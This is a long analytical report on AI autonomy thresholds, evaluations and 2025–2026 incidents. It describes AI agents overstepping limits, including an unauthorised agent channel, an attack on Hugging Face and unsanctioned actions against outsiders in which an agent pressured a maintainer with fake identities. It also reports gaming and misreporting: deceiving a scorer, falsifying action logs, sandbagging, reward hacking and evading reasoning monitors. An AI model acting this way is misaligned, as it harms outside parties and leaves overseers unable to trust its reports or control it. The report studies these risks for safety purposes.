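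In 2025, Google DeepMind based a safety argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on these abilities. It argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people to cause severe harm, and it used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. An argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm is called an inability argument.

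*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise about stealth. It gives two examples of enormous damage from a single change that had passed through ordinary controls. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither case involved exceptional secrecy. The reviewers attributed the damage to access to a privileged system and the failure of the usual checks.

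Both cases were accidents, which limits what they can show about a saboteur. Companies make so many changes that a few go badly wrong by chance, but that doesn't mean a model could reliably choose a disastrous change in advance and get it through review. Still, the examples make it hard to argue that severe harm always requires stealth at the level of the best humans. How much concealment is needed probably depends on the plan. A model that makes one destructive change has to get through review once and may not care who finds out afterwards, while a model that distorts safety research for months has to avoid discovery the whole time.

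The reviewers also describe harm in two stages, where one model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model would need less ability than one that had to do everything itself. They add that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make AI products more useful, so a developer's ordinary work may build the abilities that the safety argument relies on a model lacking.

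### The condition for a shared indicator

A single autonomy threshold can indicate the risk of both misuse and loss of control only if each requires some minimum level of autonomy. If misuse requires autonomy *M* and loss of control requires autonomy *L*, the threshold *T* must be no higher than the lower of the two, or *T* ≤ min(*M*, *L*). A developer whose model falls below *T* can then make an inability argument that covers both malicious users and misaligned models.

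A model above *T* isn't necessarily dangerous, because autonomy can be necessary for a harm without being enough to cause it. For example, *The Closing Window* argues that some models might replicate widely but still be far from capable of large-scale harm. Once a model crosses the threshold, though, the developer loses the easiest argument for its safety and needs a different one.

*M* and *L* also depend on the operation and the help available. A skilled gang that plans every stage needs less from a model than a beginner does, so *M* should reflect the most capable people the developer expects to face. *L* should reflect the access the model actually has, including access inside the company.

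Suppose a developer could measure autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale and all the numbers here are invented.

| Harm | Autonomy needed | What else it needs | Effect of a threshold at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user runs a large scam operation | 40 | A person to supply accounts and money, and to deal with some failures | Safeguards are due just as the harm becomes possible |
| A model escapes and replicates without help | 60 | A way past the developer's security | The warning comes 20 points early |
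| A model sabotages safety work inside the developer | 30 | The ability to conceal what it is doing | The warning comes 10 points late |

If the developer considered only the first two harms, 40 would be a sensible threshold. It is the lower of the two requirements, and it also gives advance notice of escape. If the developer built a new model every three months and each scored five points higher than the last, it would have a year to prepare between crossing the threshold and facing a model that could escape. A threshold of 60 would give no advance notice of escape and would leave the developer exposed to misuse for that whole year.

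Suppose the company builds a model that scores 35 and is good at concealment. An outside user couldn't run the scam operation with it, and the model couldn't survive on its own, so the company treats it as safe and puts it to work on safety experiments. It already has enough autonomy to commit sabotage there. A second model with the same score but bad at concealment could attempt the same thing, but its overseers would catch it. The company can't tell the two models apart by their autonomy scores.

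Lowering the threshold to 30 would meet the condition for all three harms. But the company would then have to prepare for sabotage by every model that scored above 30, including those that can't hide anything, and would impose its misuse safeguards ten points earlier than necessary. It could instead keep the threshold at 40 and measure concealment separately, much as Google's framework now tracks stealth and situational awareness as a separate level.

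The requirements may also affect one another. If the first model used its position to weaken the company's security, escape might require less than 60. The year of warning would then shrink, possibly for a later model that had taken no part in the sabotage.

### Agreement and disagreement in published threat models

The published threat models give most support to the comparison between misuse and escape. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, compared the early threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the main capabilities in all of them. All three organisations treated self-replication as a core ability that could make an AI system dangerously independent. A criminal operation could also use all of these capabilities.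 A saboteur inside a company needs none of them, however, so the agreement between the three organisations doesn't extend to sabotage.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* goes further and calls autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control. But it analyzes only AI systems that actively seek power and leaves out the passive form of loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. That could happen with a collection of fairly simple systems that each make one kind of decision, so it might never trigger an autonomy threshold. Even for the active form, the paper treats the abilities it studied as necessary contributors and doesn't claim that together they would be enough.

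*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to a shared indicator. The paper studies how AI could contribute to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, and represents each route to catastrophe as a function of the factors that affect it. For autonomous misalignment, the factors are capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. For misuse, they are capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. The misuse function omits autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and the paper states that different routes "need not involve the same combinations of properties".

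If misuse needed no autonomy, *M* would be zero, and no useful autonomy threshold could rule misuse out. Some misuse does need none. A model that answers a single question about a weapon might contribute to a terrible crime without performing any long task, which is one reason developers have separate thresholds for biology and other fields. But a fraudster running two hundred copies day and night could not direct every step, so that operation would need autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for such cases. They note that misuse may involve autonomous systems, and warn that a factor left out of a simplified function may still be relevant. Their argument therefore limits a shared autonomy threshold to misuse that depends on autonomy, but doesn't show that no such misuse exists.

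Some of the disagreement is also about what "autonomy" means. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as partly an ability and partly a feature of how people deploy a system, including how much freedom they give it.

They raise a more serious difficulty for sabotage. They don't multiply their factors together, because the product would be zero whenever any factor was zero, which would make every factor necessary. One of their objections to this is that a single action can have lasting consequences even if the system does nothing more. On the invented scale, a model that could do lasting damage with one change to the right piece of code might need an autonomy of only 5. The developer would then have to set its threshold so low that nearly every model crossed it, or rely on something other than autonomy to warn of sabotage.

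Clymer and colleagues come closest to the order in the illustration. They argue that sabotage and unauthorised internal deployment become dangers when AI agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. They set a second, potentially higher threshold at the point where agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. At that level they worry about both people stealing a model and models copying themselves out, because a leaked model could keep improving. They think models may never reach this second threshold.

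Their lower threshold depends on how much a company relies on its agents. A company crosses it when doing without agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. Two companies could therefore have the same model, with the same autonomy score, but only the one that had handed most of its research to agents would have crossed the threshold for sabotage.

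## What autonomy tests measure for each actor

Testers measure autonomy by having a model set up copies of itself on new machines, complete long technical tasks or break into a simulated company network. The tester writes the instructions, as a user would, so the score covers only what the model did on request. Whether the score also applies to a misaligned model depends on the tools and access the testers supplied, and on whether the model was trying to succeed.

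### Replication tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a suite of replication tasks called RepliBench in April 2025. AISI divided replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of storage, installing copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running. It wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the families, or in 9 counting only the hardest version of each task. The models could rent servers from cloud providers, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably.

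RepliBench tested the parts of autonomous replication separately and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. A malicious user, such as a fraudster, can discard nine failed attempts and handle the identity check in person, but a model with no accomplice has to complete every part in sequence. Claude's score was therefore a better guide to how much of the work a fraudster could hand over than to whether the model could keep itself running without help.

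In October 2026 Anthropic published a replication experiment on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole process, though only in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they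 keep improving at their past rate.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) quotes critics who object that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results do not show self-replication. The second objection matters less for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal could keep the controlling model on a computer at home and still have a network of infected devices. A model replicating on its own behalf would depend on that one computer, which the police could seize to end the operation.

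### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hired skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

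*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50 per cent time horizon. If *b* were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 67 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of two-hour tasks.

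A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon may not be able to do every job that takes a person a day, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and most have answers that a computer can check.

Models' abilities have been outgrowing what the tests can reliably measure. METR (2026) said in January that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish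 a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is far longer than the two-hour checkpoint in Meta's framework and the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint Anthropic adopted in 2024.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. An error of this size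 matters because a capability threshold is set at a level of capability, not a rate of growth. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer's model could have crossed a threshold more than four months earlier than the developer thought.

Equal steps on METR's scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

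METR's tasks give the model a clear brief, as a client would give a freelancer, rather than asking it to assist a criminal or commit sabotage. The score measures a general ability that the model could use in both roles, but it only approximates how well the model would perform in either.

For misuse, the time horizon may overstate how much autonomy the job requires. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could share the work. A fraudster's scam messages can be shared out in the same way, so two hundred copies of a model with a one-hour horizon might write them all day, provided the fraudster dealt with anything that took longer.

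The 50 per cent horizon may overstate a misaligned model's chances of success. A 50 per cent success rate is useful to a person who can check the result and ask for another attempt, but a model that has to keep its own servers running needs to succeed nearly every time. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

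A model acting alone would also have to make its own strategic decisions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

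### Simulated company networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through. AISI says its earlier ranges started after the attacker had already gained access to the network. They had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

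AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to see whether models could discover one in a network that experts had tried to secure.

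AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
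| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models.

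Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had planned. Each condition matters differently for the two actors.

With the safeguards off, the test represents a user who is not subject to the developer's misuse safeguards, such as someone with a stolen copy. An ordinary customer who asked the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would face those safeguards, so AISI says the results do not reflect performance in public use. The results may be closer to what a misaligned model could do, since a model that refuses dangerous requests from users could still take the same actions for its own aims.

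The lack of defenders in the tests helps both actors, but it probably makes the result a less reliable guide to what a misaligned model could do inside its developer. Such a model might lose its access the first time anyone noticed what it was doing, whereas a criminal caught in one company's network can try another's.

The extra starting access is a clear flaw if the test is meant to represent an outside attacker. It is less of a flaw for an internal agent, because the developer has already given the agent accounts and permissions for its work. But Zero Energy simulates an ordinary company, so success there doesn't show that a model could compromise its own developer's systems.

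The security company Irregular measured evasion separately from other attack skills, and its results suggest that the two don't necessarily improve together. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evasion, where Sol had scored 51. Concealment matters more to a misaligned model than to most criminals, so the gain in attack skills may have increased the risk of misuse more than the risk of loss of control. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though GPT-6 Astra has since broken into Zero Energy, which was hardened but undefended.

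### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the full test of about a thousand attempts and checks that the model had enough room to finish its work.

Malicious users work as hard as testers to get the most out of a model, and there are more of them. If one finds better instructions or tools than the testers did, the model becomes more useful to that person without any change to its weights. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what misuse could achieve. On AISI's earlier ranges, Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks its scores may slightly understate what open-weight models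 can do, because it had not tuned those models for the tests.

Price also matters, because an attacker can pay for repeated attempts. According to The Decoder, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 attempts with the cheaper model would cost about as much as one with Claude. If each of those 71 attempts had only a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^71, or about 97 per cent. A misaligned model with the same chance per attempt would have only a 5 per cent chance overall if engineers would restrict it after a single failure.

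Refusals can also lower a score, because a model may decline a task it could do. A malicious user might find a way to make it comply. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gives a conservative upper bound on ability. Testers can make this correction because a refusal usually shows in the record.

Scores can also be too high because some models satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to find runs where this happens and rescores them. Apart from reward hacking, a model can't pass a hard test unless it can do the task, so a high score is strong evidence about both actors and is easier to interpret than a low one.

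### Sandbagging and recognising tests

When a model fails because the testers used poor tools, better tools will help. But more effort from the testers may change nothing if the model is sandbagging, because it is deliberately performing below its ability.

Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes a failed test much weaker support for a developer's inability argument. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to replicate. A model that lacks the ability always fails the test, and a model that has it and tries fails 5 per cent of the time. If every able model tries, a failure reduces the chance that this one can replicate from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If one able model in five would fail on purpose, the same failure reduces it only to about 19 per cent.

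Sandbagging can also hide a risk of misuse. If a model deliberately fails a replication test, the company may release it without the safeguards that a higher score would have triggered. If a fraudster later asks the model to do the same task, it has no particular reason to underperform.

OpenAI has been unusually direct about its limited ability to detect sandbagging. Transformer quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it did not like. This is one employee's suspicion, and the card's statement is about what OpenAI could detect, not what Astra had done. The card also reports extensive test results suggesting that Astra is better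 aligned than earlier models, but some of those results would be less convincing if Astra could underperform unnoticed.

A model can also sandbag without any long-term aim. Researchers took a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that had been trained against covert behaviour and trained it further to make it more capable. In a test that gave the model no goal to protect, sandbagging rose from 0 of 600 samples to 14, or just over 2 per cent. In many of the 14, the model reasoned about what the test was for and how its answers would be scored, then tried to satisfy the scoring instead of simply answering.

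To sandbag selectively, a model must recognise when it is being tested. Evidence that models can do this goes back at least to Nolan (2025), *'I think you're testing me'*, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being evaluated. The model told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make it harder to rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra performed below its ability, though neither shows that it did, because written reasoning is one of the main places where testers would look for an intention to underperform. If a model recognised a test without mentioning it, testers would have even less evidence to examine.

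GPT-6.2 Astra may well have detected that it was in a simulation, but this probably did little to distort the Zero Energy result, because the model still had to break into the network. This would be a greater concern if the model had failed, since AISI would then have needed to determine whether it was unable to get in or had stopped trying.

### Testing what a model tends to do

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes don't show whether the model would ever break into a network unasked while doing another task, such as repairing a company's website. To find out, testers need to give the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave.

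A common design uses a second model to simulate the tested model's surroundings. The second model writes the instructions, sends messages as the user and invents the results of each tool the tested model tries to use. If the tested model refuses to continue or appears to recognise the test, the second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Testers can create many situations this way with little effort, but the tested model also gets many chances to detect that its surroundings are artificial.

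OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on some very difficult hacking problems, in which a model proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text. As a decoy, OpenAI hid a second such text in the test's own software, outside the system the model had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent.

Other testers got less reassuring results. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which the same model went beyond its assigned scope, including by attempting attacks on people who maintain open-source software. Gooding was writing for Socket, a security company with a commercial interest in such attacks. The two findings are compatible, because a model that respects a boundary in one test may cross a different boundary in another.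 GPT-6 Astra might also have recognised the decoy, in which case it would score zero whether or not it would respect the limits of a real job.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *q* on each task, the chance that it behaves well on *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 300 tasks and a *q* of 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 300 tasks without misbehaviour can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, a company whose agents do 100,000 tasks a day could face 1,000 incidents a day. OpenAI accepts in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

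Misuse also involves propensity, because a model's tendency to refuse affects how much help a criminal can get. Testers can measure this tendency more directly than a misaligned model's propensity, because they can play the malicious user and try to talk the model into complying, much as a real criminal would. OpenAI says this kind of testing showed GPT-6 Astra to be significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. For a misaligned model, testers have to find out how it behaves when nobody is pushing it to do anything, and their presence may change that behavior.

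Developers already base decisions on propensity tests. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model internally, and Google's rule for accepting misalignment risk also takes propensity into account. These tests are most useful when a model fails them. GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 48 per cent gave OpenAI a definite problem to correct. GPT-6 Astra's result of zero could mean that OpenAI had corrected it, that the behaviour appears only in other settings, or that the model detected the test.

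## Incidents so far and who was acting in them

Real incidents can provide evidence about whether the aim came from a person who wanted the result or from the model itself, which test scores cannot do because testers set the model's aim in an evaluation. In two attacks, one in 2025 and one in 2026, people gave models a job and left them to do most or all of it. In two other cases, both in July 2026, models under evaluation attacked outsiders without being asked to.

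### People who left the work to a model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

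Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. They also decided whether Claude could use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

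The operators therefore made only the few decisions that needed the most judgement. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including credentials that did not work.

Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests, and it could not see any work the group did with other tools. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the campaign from the policy institute IAPS, adds that nobody outside knows what the operation achieved. It still describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets.

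A year later, this way of working had become cheap. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that one hacker allegedly used agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that they were still supervising the work.

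In November 2026 Google reported a cyberattack that its analysts believe was the first AI ran with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers had built a system of several agents that finds weaknesses in widely used software and exploits them automatically. Data on their server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

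People still built this system and chose its purpose, so "fully automated" describes only the intrusion itself. The system ran partly on models hosted on local machines, so closing the hackers' accounts with an AI company might have weakened the operation without ending it. Google's analysts found that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave plenty of traces for investigators.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

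In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they set up without permission. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

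Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

The agents' main motive was to pass the test. They had already worked out the hidden texts, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer,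 89 in task solutions or other agents' work, and 21 in helping or strengthening the group.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which one tried to.

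The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. METR concluded that the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. That conclusion is less certain than the figures suggest, because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

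Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI was not directing these agents and did not understand what was happening, which arguably meets the European code's definition. Once OpenAI identified the problem, it stopped the evaluation within a day or so and reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July. The incident did not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control.

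### The British case

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case from the same month, in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

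In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been with Mythos 5, or about 21 per cent of the 43 runs with that model. This rate should not be expected elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

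### Abilities, access and safeguards

| Case | Who supplied the aim | Starting access | Safeguards absent or overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A state-sponsored group | Accounts with Anthropic | Claude's refusals failed because the operators misled it about the purpose of the work |
| Attack on French websites, 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers | Their own system, with commercial and locally hosted models | Not reported |
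| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI set the tasks, and the agents chose the attack | OpenAI's computers and an internal service for installing software | Misuse filters were off, nobody monitored the agents' reasoning, and staff missed early warnings |
| AISI, 2026 | AISI set the challenge, and the agents chose to target outsiders | The open internet | Misuse filters were off, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live |

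The same abilities recur regardless of who set the goal. Models found and exploited weaknesses, carried out long, multi-step jobs, and built on earlier results. In at least three of the four cases, several agents also divided the work or passed it on. The spies and the July agents used much the same skills, which is evidence for treating autonomy as a shared indicator.

However, the overlap partly reflects which cases are available to compare. All four involve hacking, and in the two July cases the models were taking hacking tests when they overstepped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse operations in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. A fraud operation and a model that sabotages safety research might have much less in common.

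None of the attacks depended on a model earning money or copying itself to new machines to survive. The spies and hackers had their own resources, and OpenAI and AISI paid to run the July agents. OpenAI had also launched enough agents for them to form a group of hundreds without replicating. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether replication is a good warning sign of misuse or loss of control.

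The access each actor started with mattered a lot. The spies began outside every organisation they attacked and had to hide their purpose from Anthropic's model. OpenAI's agents began with computing power, access to an internal service for installing software and, in some cases, enough budget to run for days. The research model might have been just as autonomous if a customer had been using it, but it would have had fewer opportunities to use that autonomy.

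The agents inside OpenAI also got far without trying hard to hide from people. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed on 7 July although the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were working together. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case argued from accidents at other companies that a model may not need expert stealth to do serious damage, and the events at OpenAI support that argument.

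OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. The alert would have helped only if it had received a better response than earlier alerts did.

### An alignment failure or a security failure

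Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that the AI safety community largely saw the July incidents as an alignment crisis that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while security practitioners largely saw them as failures by companies to take basic precautions.

The best argument for the alignment view is that weak barriers explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that many had recognised as out of bounds. OpenAI found part of the explanation in training runs that contributed to the research model, where agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Both behaviours became more common as training went on. Stronger barriers would have contained that tendency without removing it.

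The problem extended beyond one company's model, since Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what drove the agents in the most serious ones. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

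Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two groups, though they see the incidents mainly as a security matter. Their best argument is that a company can limit what an agent does without first determining the agent's goals. They think known control measures would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that investing more in control would probably achieve more than investing the same amount in alignment. They don't think old security methods will be enough, because more capable agents will be harder to control and the research is unfinished.

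They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify specific dangers and build defences against each, starting with hacking, which agents can now do autonomously. They are somewhat reassured that the public learned of these agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

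One OpenAI experiment bears on both arguments. OpenAI repeated the hacking evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the unusual setting, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on precautions. But instructions work by changing what a model tries to do, so some of the improvement may come from a change in propensity rather than a stronger barrier.

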